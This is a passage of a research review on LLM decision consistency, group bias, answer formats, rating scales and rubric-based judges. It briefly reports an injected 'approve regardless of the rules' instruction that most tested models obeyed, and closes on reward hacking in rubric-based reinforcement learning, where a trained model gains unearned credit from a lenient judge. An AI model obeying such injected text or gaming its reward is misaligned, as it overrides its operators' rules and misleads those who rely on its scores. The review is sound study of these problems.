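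Models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label 30 items in ten contracts, 12 times each under four slightly different conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label all 12 times for 25 of the items, but four of those labels were wrong. Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe, gave the same label every time for 24 items, and three of those were wrong.

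Both experiments also offer a little evidence on how the requested output affects steadiness. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, asking for a written rationale before the verdict raised agreement between models from different providers. Agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rules and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. Higher agreement doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate.

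*Same Scores, Different Decisions* varied how much output a model had to produce and in what order. One change altered 15 of 90 labels from the small model Qwen-3.5-4B, correcting nine errors and introducing three. These changes altered five to seven of the 90 labels from Gemini 3.5 Flash, about as many as repeating the run unchanged did.

### Steady verdicts that react to irrelevant details

Rerunning the same case measures only one kind of consistency. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) also measured how often changing an irrelevant detail changed the verdict. They gave 18 models transcripts from a set of 3,000 real customer-service calls and asked yes-or-no questions about the human agent's performance, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. They then varied 13 kinds of detail,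 including the agent's name, past performance scores, and the formality of the agent's language. The table gives the results for three models.

| Model | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Verdicts that changed with an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.0% | 10.9% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its verdict on a rerun, but an irrelevant detail changed about one verdict in ten. A company that tested reliability by submitting each transcript twice would have missed this problem. DeepSeek-R1 would have done far worse on the same test, but irrelevant details changed its verdicts only slightly more often than reruns did.

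The last column averages all 13 kinds of detail, and some had much more influence than others. Across the 18 models, changing only the agent's name to suggest a different ethnicity changed 6.0% of verdicts. Adding cultural markers to the agent's speech as well, such as a few words of Spanish, raised the figure to 9.7%. Showing the model coaching notes from earlier reviews changed the most verdicts, 16.4%.

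These rates count changes in both directions, so they don't show whether one group did worse overall. If a new name turned as many verdicts from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no", the two groups would have the same pass rate. All the models answered in the same format, so the audit can't show whether another format would have produced fewer changes. It does show that changing the name can change the verdict even when the format is yes-or-no and the answers are perfectly repeatable.

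Explicit instructions to be fair reduced the share of changed verdicts by 4.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but raised it by 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### JSON as a debiasing device

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) directly tested whether JSON output protects decisions from the influence of an irrelevant emotional story. It could plausibly do so, because a model that must fill in a few fields has less room to generate sympathetic reasoning that sways its decision.

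The study's nine cases covered loans, emergency triage and appeals against university grades, and explicit rules determined the correct decision in each. In one, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 applied to refinance a mortgage. The minimum score was 680, so the correct decision was denial. One version of the application added a vivid account of hardship, and another added a neutral passage of similar length. The researchers measured the difference in approval rates between the two versions.

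Chun and Elkins planned 5,760 trials to compare the formats: eight models, nine cases, two versions of each case, two output formats and 20 repetitions. An emotional story lowered the approval rate by 0.8 points in free text and by 0.5 points in JSON. They report the difference between the formats as 0.2 points (the figures are rounded) and conclude that JSON does not account for the models' resistance to emotional stories.

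This result is limited mainly because there was hardly any bias for JSON to remove. The emotional stories barely changed decisions with or without JSON, and in the main experiment, with about 14,600 responses, they lowered the approval rate by only 0.1 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how JSON would affect a model that was susceptible to such stories.

The estimated difference of 0.2 points is also imprecise. The effect in each format has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Chun and Elkins give no margin for the difference, but it is about 5 points if the two estimates are independent. JSON could therefore have reduced or increased the influence of the stories by a few points without the experiment detecting it.

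Cases that require judgment would make a better test. Chun and Elkins tried three, including one where the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress" by a deadline. There the emotional story raised the approval rate by 8.2 points, although the interval of −1.5 to 17.9 includes zero. They did not compare formats on these cases.

In *Judge AI* (2026), where models ruled on an appeal against a criminal conviction, several newer models' rulings were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was. The effect varied, and at one temperature setting Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the conviction of a sympathetic defendant. Comparing JSON and free text on such a case could test whether the format reduces this influence.

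Requiring JSON does not block every improper influence. In another test, Chun and Elkins added a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules, and the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, even though the models still had to answer in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the instruction almost completely, but the other seven models largely complied.

The format comparison covers only average approval rates, so it doesn't show whether JSON made repeated decisions steadier. The researchers could extract a decision from every free-text response, but from only 96.0% of the JSON trials.

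### Group gaps and individual arbitrariness

A decision-maker can treat two groups almost equally on average and still treat individuals arbitrarily. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured both group disparities and arbitrariness in the same set of decisions, using consumer complaints from the CFPB's public database.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three settings (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Their instructions were to change how the complaint sounded but keep every fact. This adapts a method linguists have long used, in which people hear the same content in different voices and judge the speakers.

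Three systems then chose a remedy for each version: no action, action without payment, or payment. Each of the two GPT models judged its own rewrites and returned a single choice, while Jev judged both sets and returned a probability for each remedy. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier analysis.

Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-status style received slightly more generous remedies. Payment rates differed by less than half a percentage point across these styles. The largest gap was 0.47 points, for education in GPT-4o-mini, which is about 5% of that model's overall payment rate. Urban, suburban and rural styles made no detectable difference.

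Individual decisions varied much more. When two versions of the same complaint differed only in style, GPT-4o-mini decided to pay one and not the other 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. Jev did so 2.6% to 3.3% of the time, depending on which set of rewrites it judged. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini's decision about payment was not the same across all 36 styles.

Simple arithmetic explains how a small gap can coexist with frequent disagreement. Let a be the share of complaints that win payment only in the first of two styles, and b the share that win it only in the second:

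gap between the groups = a − b

disagreement between the versions = a + b

Suppose a is 2.1% and b is 1.7%. The gap is then 0.4 percentage points, but 3.8% of complainants would receive a different decision in the other style. If an intervention moved both shares to 1.9%, a fairness audit that measured only the gap would show complete success, even though 3.8% of complainants would still receive a different decision in the other style.

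Most of the variation had little to do with the group a style was meant to represent. Priest broke down the variation in Jev's probability of payment across versions of the same complaint. Style effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for 1.6% of it. About 47% came from which model had written the rewrite, 39% mostly from the particular wording, and 12% from the order of the options and differences between repeated runs.

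All of this instability occurred under a fixed output format. The GPT models answered in JSON, and Jev chose among three defined options. Priest had no free-text arm, so the study can't show whether the format made decisions more or less steady. The JSON template also listed the remedy before the explanation, which may have affected how steady GPT-4o-mini's choices were.

Replacing single labels with probabilities did not help much either. Jev's average scores varied less between versions of a complaint than its top choices did, but complainants receive a decision, not a score. Priest set a cutoff at which Jev would pay as many complainants as GPT-4o-mini did. At this cutoff, Jev's decisions disagreed between versions 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the options lowered its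 disagreement rate only to 3.2%.

### Rewriting every complaint in one style

Priest's proposed remedy standardizes the input to the decision, not the output. GPT-4o-mini first rewrote each complaint in a plain, neutral and polite style, with events in chronological order. The decision-making systems then received the rewritten text and answered in the same format as before. Any improvement therefore doesn't show how requiring JSON or another fixed output format affects decisions.

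GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps were associated mainly with the complaints' vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, and much less with what the complaints alleged. That was a good reason to try removing the differences in style, which should close the gaps if style was causing them.

The test used 500 complaints in all 36 styles. In the table, no action scores 0, action without payment scores 1 and payment scores 2. For Jev, the score is an average weighted by the probability of each remedy. A positive gap means the older, college-educated or higher-status style scored higher.

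| | Original style | One standard style | Average over three standard styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: education gap | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini: status gap | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Jev: age gap | 0.015 | −0.012 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Jev: education gap | 0.008 | −0.007 | within 0.001 of zero |
| GPT-4o-mini: average difference between two versions | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.120 |
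| Jev: average difference between two versions | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.068 |

Rewriting complaints in one standard style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The same rewrites reversed two of Jev's gaps, and it then slightly favored younger and less educated styles. A company that tested the rewriting with one system but used it with another could therefore introduce a new bias.

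The reductions for GPT-4o-mini look smaller when measured by who received payment. The education gap fell 78%, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the status gap fell 48%, from 0.80 to 0.42. Priest also repeated the decisions for 100 of the complaints, with and without the rewriting, on a single day. The estimates from this smaller sample were too imprecise to confirm the reductions for GPT-4o-mini, but Jev's reversals appeared again.

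Standardizing did not make individual decisions detectably steadier. The average difference between two versions of a complaint hardly changed for Jev, and the small drop for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. Priest offers a plausible explanation, that the standardizing rewrite is itself a new paraphrase. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each of the 36 versions separately, so their style became similar but their wording still differed, and the systems were sensitive to wording. Some of the original style also survived, particularly in the vocabulary.

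Averaging decisions over three standard styles (plain, formal and simple) reduced the differences in scores by 18% to 19%. Averaging any three decisions would produce part of this reduction, because averaging reduces noise. Combining the styles also made little difference to who received payment. When GPT-4o-mini decided by majority vote across the three styles, disagreement about payment fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be due to chance, and the number of model calls tripled.

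The models that wrote the 36 styles were told to keep the facts but did not always do so, which might have explained some of the instability. Two other models compared a sample of rewrites with the originals and flagged fact changes that could affect the remedy, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% of the sample and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. But when Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o-mini's versions still disagreed about payment 94% as often as before.

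The standardizing step carries the same risk. At least one of the two checking models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardized complaints, though both did in only 0.2%. The systems remained about as responsive as before to important facts, such as a documented bank error. But the rewritten complaints were less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable and needs help. Priest recommends using the standardized text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the case record and any human reviewer.

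## Fixed answer options and rating scales

The systems Priest tested had to choose among three remedies for each complaint. They could not answer that a key document was missing, or that two remedies were equally reasonable. A closed set of answers can affect a result even when a model follows the format perfectly, because it removes answers such as "neither" and "it depends". It also gives each option a position, such as first or last, and models often favor certain positions whatever the options contain.

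A closed set of options also turns a graded view into a category, which can make a tiny preference look large. Suppose a model compares pairs of equally qualified candidates from two groups, A and B. Its preference for the candidate from A averages 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points across pairs. If the preferences are normally distributed and the model must name a winner, it will pick the candidate from A 72% of the time. Group B's selection rate is then 0.39 times group A's. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a group. If the model may instead declare a tie whenever the difference is below one point, it will almost always do so.

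### Choosing between matched résumés

The preferences in this example are invented, but Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found the same ratio of 0.39 in an audit of nine open-weight models. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. The versions differed only in a section on community involvement, activities and interests, which in most versions suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through cues ranging from explicit to subtle. Every résumé listed the same proficiency in English.

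Nine models made 41,717 comparisons between résumés under instructions that forbade ties, allowed them or encouraged them. When ties were forbidden, the selection-rate ratio against Anglo candidates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

Chen and Xiao attribute the ratio to two tendencies in the models. When forced to choose, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. They also tended to pick fuller résumés, usually choosing a version with the additional section over one without it. Résumés with a neutral version of the section won 64.8% of these comparisons, and those with versions that suggested a background, including the Anglo one, won between 58.8% and 63.4%.

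Either tendency can produce a gap between groups if the comparison is unbalanced. If a model picks the first candidate 90% of the time, and the minority candidate is listed first in only a fifth of the pairs, the model will pick the minority candidate 26% of the time. A preference for fuller résumés will favor the group whose résumés contain more text.

However, these habits don't fully explain the 0.39. Chen and Xiao presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first candidate would have selected both equally often, for a ratio of 1. Both the Anglo and minority versions also had the additional section. A weak but consistent preference, as in the invented example, would also fit the results. When the models scored résumés one at a time, any common gap between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points out of 100. A gap that small hardly matters in a score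 but could still decide a forced choice between otherwise equal candidates.

The forced-choice result is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model prefers one group, but it may still predict the model's choice when an employer has a single vacancy. If the model must choose between equally good candidates, even a very weak preference can determine who gets the job.

### Does comparison create bias or reveal it?

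In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern but concluded that forced choices reveal real bias. They converted existing bias tests into two forms. In one, the model answered a yes-or-no question about one person, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a math teacher. In the other, it chose between Mary and James. The questions didn't contain enough information to determine a right answer.

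All ten open models in the main experiment showed larger gender gaps in most of the tests when they had to choose between a woman and a man than when they judged each separately. In scenarios that offered someone an advantage, Llama-3.1-70B chose the woman about 89% of the time, a gap of 77 points, but showed almost no gap when it judged women and men separately. Asking the models to reason step by step widened the gaps, and without that instruction Llama's gap was 24 points.

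Marcuzzi and colleagues then added the option "Prefer not to answer". The table shows its effect on three models in the same scenarios.

| Model | Gender gap when forced to choose | Share of neutral answers when allowed | Gender gap among the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.4 points | 91.9% | 32.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.6 points | 38.4% | 35.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10.0 points | 96.3% | 1.4 points |

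A neutral option can thus leave a gap among the definite answers, or even widen it, so Chen and Xiao's near-universal ties are not proof that their models had no preference. But the practical effect also depends on how many answers are definite. Llama-3.1-70B gave a definite answer in only 8.1% of cases, so its 32.6-point gap amounts to 2.6 points across all cases. Whether the overall outcome is fair depends mostly on how the organization handles the other 91.9%.

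When forced to choose, models sometimes wrote that they were picking at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues checked this by swapping the order of the options. Llama-3.1-70B picked the same gender both times in 89.8% of these cases, whereas random picks would have matched about half the time.

The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because a forced choice can reveal a real preference and also exaggerate its size. Both studies found little difference between groups when models judged people separately, but a large difference when models had to compare people without a good reason to prefer either.

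### When paired options help

Asking a model to compare two options caused no significant extra bias when Marcuzzi and colleagues' questions contained enough information to determine the answer. On such questions, a model can even choose correctly between paired options after getting a yes/no version wrong.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compared answer formats on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Qwen2.5-7B was right only 26.3% of the time when asked to answer yes or no to whether A causes B. Its accuracy was 98.8% when it chose between "A causes B" and "B causes A".

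The model seems to have had the relevant information in both cases. Ding and Zhang trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token. On 80 such questions, this classifier recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time for every model they tested, while the models' own yes/no answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. They conclude that the main obstacle was the yes/no format rather than a lack of information.

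The paired question may also have been easier, because it presupposes that one of the two things causes the other. A "no" in the original format could mean that the cause runs the other way or that there is no causal link. The models were small or old by late-2026 standards, so a current model might not have this difficulty. Still, the result shows that a wrong answer to a yes/no question is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

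### Political and value questions

Researchers often use political questionnaires to measure whether a model leans left or right. These questionnaires usually offer a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the model's answers do not always match what it writes when it is free to explain its view.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions about ten contentious topics in both multiple-choice and free-text formats. Across the seven open models, answers in the two formats fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58.

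Multiple choice also made the answers more sensitive to politically loaded words. The researchers asked the same questions in two vocabularies, for example "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of words reversed which side a model supported at these rates:

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

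GPT-6 Luna produced nearly all the multiple-choice reversals among the closed models. Its reversal rate was 20.9%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed below 1%.

In eight of the ten models, though, free-text answers shifted more than multiple-choice answers when the question contained a political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services. The comparison also depends on how researchers score free text. Three language models did the scoring, and using only one of them would have given the open models a free-text reversal rate between 7.8% and 20.5%, depending on which one was used. The two formats also involved somewhat different tasks, so the gap between them is not due only to the answer options.

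When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated a question, multiple-choice answers varied less than free-text answers, but loaded words reversed the multiple-choice answers more often. Consistency on a rerun was a poor guide to robustness, as it was with Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' call transcripts.

The order of the answer options can make a model look ideological. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out how the Political Compass Test scores answers. The test uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social axis. Anyone who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 4.4 out of 10 toward the authoritarian end of the social axis. A model that tends to choose the first option would therefore look authoritarian even if it ignored the statements.

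Debevc and colleagues countered this by reversing the order of the answers, the order of their labels, or both, and averaging the results. This cancels out habits based on position or labels and moves the score to zero. However, consistently moderate answers would also score zero. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, scored near the center because its answers had no consistent political direction, not because they were centrist.

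A tendency to answer "no" can also be mistaken for a political leaning. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire, but that this lean did not predict how nine leading models voted on 48 real referenda. Two of them voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, so a test with only progressive proposals would have made them look conservative.

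Adding a neutral option can change a model's apparent values even more than reordering the answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. It ranked some countries' lives above others' on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but consistently rated them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

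A neutral option can also remove too much information. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, allowing the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The preferences they expressed better predicted their choices in concrete dilemmas, where they had to pick a side. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models gave so few definite answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

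### The order and direction of a rating scale

A rating scale is also a list of options, so it can produce the same position effects even when a judge sees only one answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade texts on a five-point scale with a description for each score. They varied the order of the scores so that each one appeared equally often in each position. A judge without a position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time.

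When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Because the judges' position biases differ, no single list order is neutral for all of them.

Reordering the score options changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data. When a judge scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

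Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders works about as well as balancing every position exactly. Randomizing the order turns a position bias into noise, which averaging can reduce. For the judges that benefited, three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two-thirds as much as ten orders did.

Even the direction of the numbers matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scales so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, kept the descriptions the same, and converted the scores back. They also reran the original scale, to separate the effect of the reversal from ordinary variation between runs. On a test of summaries, two judges looked almost equally robust to the reversal until the researchers took this variation into account:

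| Judge | Same score on a rerun | Same score with the scale reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

Reversing the rating scale reduced Gemma's agreement with itself by 17 points but gpt-5.4's by about 4. The reversal lowered agreement by more than two points beyond ordinary variation in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues conclude that judges rely partly on the numbers as well as the descriptions. Scores on the usual scale may not be wrong by the same amount, because a scale on which 1 is best is less familiar and a judge may make more mistakes with it. The researchers suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the results, and report that this did not weaken agreement with human judgments.

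### How many points a scale has

The clearest evidence that a scale can change a gap between groups comes from human raters. In *Scaling Down Inequality*, Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik (2019) studied a North American university that switched its teaching evaluations from a 10-point to a 6-point scale. In the most male-dominated fields, students rated male instructors higher than female instructors on the 10-point scale, but the gap disappeared after the switch.

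Other things might have changed at the university at the same time, so Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment. Participants all read the same lecture transcript and rated the instructor, but the researchers randomly varied the instructor's gender and the number of points on the scale. The experiment gave the same result. Rivera and Tilcsik suggest that people associate a perfect 10 with brilliance, and brilliance more readily with men, but that a 6 out of 6 doesn't have the same associations.

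The shorter scale gave the stereotype less opportunity to affect the rating, which is an improvement if ratings influence promotions, but it did not necessarily make anyone less prejudiced. The result also does not show that six points is the right number for a language model. Xu and colleagues varied the length of their judges' scale and found that position bias was usually weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine, but they did not measure gaps between groups.

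### Which options to offer

When a model compares people, the evidence favors having it judge each person separately first and allowing ties. This keeps a negligible difference from deciding the outcome. But if the organization sends tied candidates back to the model with an instruction to pick one, the gap from the forced choice can return. Drawing lots among the tied candidates would avoid this.

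Paired options work better for questions with a correct answer that must be one of the two. If both could be wrong, the list needs a third option. For scores, presenting the options in a few random orders is an easy way to reduce position bias, but it does not reduce a preference for one group that persists in every order.

An audit should use the same answer options as the real system. If the audit forces a choice but the real screening tool allows ties, the tool can look discriminatory when it isn't. An audit that allows ties can also make a tool look fair when in practice it must pick a winner. Testing both versions, and reporting the share of neutral answers and the gap between groups among the other answers, would show how much of the measured bias depends on the options.

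## Rubrics for judging answers and for training models

A rubric restricts the reasons a judge can use to reach a verdict, unlike answer options, which restrict the verdicts themselves. Organizations use rubrics to score finished answers, and developers also use them to train models to write answers that score well. Scoring provides the best evidence that rubrics reduce bias, but the clearest evidence of harm comes from training.

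### One writing sample, two names

David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, tested a rubric on human teachers. In his study, described in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021), 1,549 US teachers graded a second-grade boy's short account of his weekend. Each teacher saw one of two versions, identical except that the boy's brother was named either "Dashawn," suggesting a Black author, or "Connor," suggesting a white one.

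The teachers first used a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no definition of grade level. About 35% of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The same teachers then used a four-level rubric for how well the writer recounted an event. The gap disappeared, with about 37% giving each version one of the top two ratings.

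The experiment doesn't show that specific criteria alone removed the gap. Teachers always used the rubric second, and it had fewer levels. The number of levels can matter by itself, as Rivera and Tilcsik found when a shorter scale removed a gender gap in teaching evaluations. The rubric was also narrower, so a teacher who expected less of a Black child in spelling or vocabulary had nowhere to record that expectation.

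The sample was also too small to rule out a remaining bias of a few points under the rubric. If about 775 teachers read each version, each gap has a margin of error of nearly five points. Teachers may also grade differently when they know the child. Quinn also notes that in earlier research, rubrics made grading more reliable only when teachers were trained to use them.

Quinn found no link between teachers' measured racial attitudes and the size of the gap, although fewer than half of them completed the test of implicit attitudes. If that result holds, changing the grading task may be more practical than identifying biased graders.

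The result may not hold for language models, because the main tests of rubrics with model judges measure agreement, not differences between groups. The closest evidence is Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' audit of customer-service calls, where changing the agent's name changed some verdicts even though the yes-or-no questions were as specific as rubric items.

### When the choice of judge hardly matters

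Language models can agree almost completely when they grade with the same rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every set of answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences in the judges' harshness explained 0.2%. Most of the remaining variance came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. More expensive models gave nearly the same scores.

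The judges also showed no sign of favoring longer answers or answers from their own model family, two common biases. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but earned about the same marks, averaging 0.875 of the maximum compared with 0.868 for Luna's.

But the criteria contributed little to this agreement. Lin's rubrics include the official answer to each question as well as the criteria, and Lin tested the effect of removing each part on 12 of the questions. With the full rubric, the judges' reliability was 0.880, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. Without the criteria, it was 0.888. Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.628 and raised the average score by 0.074 of full marks. The result therefore mainly shows the benefit of having an answer key, which organizations usually lack when they judge an essay or a customer complaint.

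The 0.2% also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If judges have the same average harshness, the share of variance that comes from the answers is:

share = (spread of answers)² / ((spread of answers)² + (disagreement between judges)²)

Suppose the judges' disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, they account for 95% of the variance in the judges' scores. If the answers are more alike and their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.043, they account for only 43%, although the judges disagree just as much.

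Lin observed this pattern on six questions, mostly essays, for which the exam boards published no grading criteria. Reliability was 0.466, about half its value on the other questions, because the judges gave every answer a similar mark. They disagreed with each other no more than on the other questions. The answers may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell which were better. Settling this would require human markers, which the experiment did not have.

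### Agreement and correctness

Comparing two judges' scores reveals only the errors they don't share, so two judges who agree may both be wrong. In Lin's breakdown, an error that both judges make about an answer would count as a difference between answers, so the 95.6% could include such errors.

Lin checked for gross errors by including blank answer sheets, which always scored zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. These checks are less informative about partly correct answers, which are harder to grade.

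*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is a stronger test because it compares model verdicts with human ratings. Its 5,003 items come from nine collections of answers, including chemistry exams, chatbot replies and essays by language learners. Three language models and Jev, the typed decision model that Priest also tested, judged the items against the same criteria.

On all seven collections that used graded levels, the language-model judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. For the learner essays, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The raters gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of their essay ratings, while no judge did so in more than 4.2%. A company that checked only whether the judges agreed with one another would have missed how much harsher they were than people.

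The researchers then took, from each of these seven collections, the 12 verdicts where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label. The language models gave the same "wrong" verdict 96.0% of the time, against an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, showed the same pattern, with 86.5% against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated most of these errors. The median verdict of a panel of judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

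Some of these errors may be disputes about the right answer. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. In that case, a rubric could lead every model to the same literal reading, which the raters did not share. The researchers present this explanation as exploratory because they looked for such conventions only after seeing the errors.

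High agreement between rubric-based judges gives an organization a reason to use the cheapest one, but trusting the scores still requires comparing them with careful human ratings or known outcomes.

### Criteria that affect one another

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines rubrics partly by their division into independent criteria. Model judges can check these criteria one at a time or all at once. Checking them all at once takes less computation, but the verdict on one criterion can then depend on which others are in the list.

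*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this effect on answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7% of criteria, but all of its verdicts matched for only 36% of the answers. The second figure is lower because an answer counts as a match only if none of its verdicts change. If an answer has ten criteria, and each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same about 30% of the time.

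When the researchers repeated an evaluation unchanged, each judge gave the same result as before at least 98% of the time, so these changes were not ordinary noise. Repeating an evaluation would therefore not reveal the problem, just as it did not reveal the effect of irrelevant details in the customer-service audit.

The researchers reduced the interference by training judges to reason about each criterion as if it were alone, with the model's own one-at-a-time verdicts as the target. On science questions, this raised the share of complete matches from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On the medical answers, it had no effect for Qwen3-32B. The one-at-a-time verdicts may also be more consistent without being more accurate.

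The experiment covered only open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so interference may be weaker in leading models. Interference also does not necessarily change the overall result of a comparison. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reached the same main conclusions whether the language models judged criteria separately or together.

Small changes in a criterion's wording might also change verdicts, but the interference experiment didn't test this. It varied which criteria were included and their order. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reworded the answers instead, and found that paraphrases that kept the meaning raised the rubric score by only about one point out of 100 on average. Individual scores could have changed more, in both directions, and the result doesn't show what happens when an organization edits the rubric.

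### From a checklist to a training reward

Developers can also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it produces. For arithmetic, a program can set the reward by checking the result. For medical advice or an essay, a model judge can score the answer against a rubric instead.

For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and the judge decides which criteria each answer meets. In the simplest case, where all the criteria describe things the answer should do, the reward is:

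reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The training software compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Over hundreds of rounds, the model learns whatever raises its reward.

When a rubric adds up points, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a dangerous fever. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to seek emergency care and 2 points each for mentioning fluids, listing common causes, explaining how to take a temperature and adding a disclaimer. An answer that never mentions emergency care can still score 8 of the 13 points.

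| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek emergency care, and nothing else | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Covers the four other items but omits emergency care | 8 of 13 | 62% |

If these were two of the model's answers, training would favor the one that leaves out the emergency. This mistake in training changes how the model answers later questions, whereas a human examiner who made it would misgrade one answer.

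### What the reward pays for

The judge can make matters worse by awarding points an answer has not earned. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Periodically, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the judge had newly begun to give credit.

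When GPT-4o-mini judged answers in medicine, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

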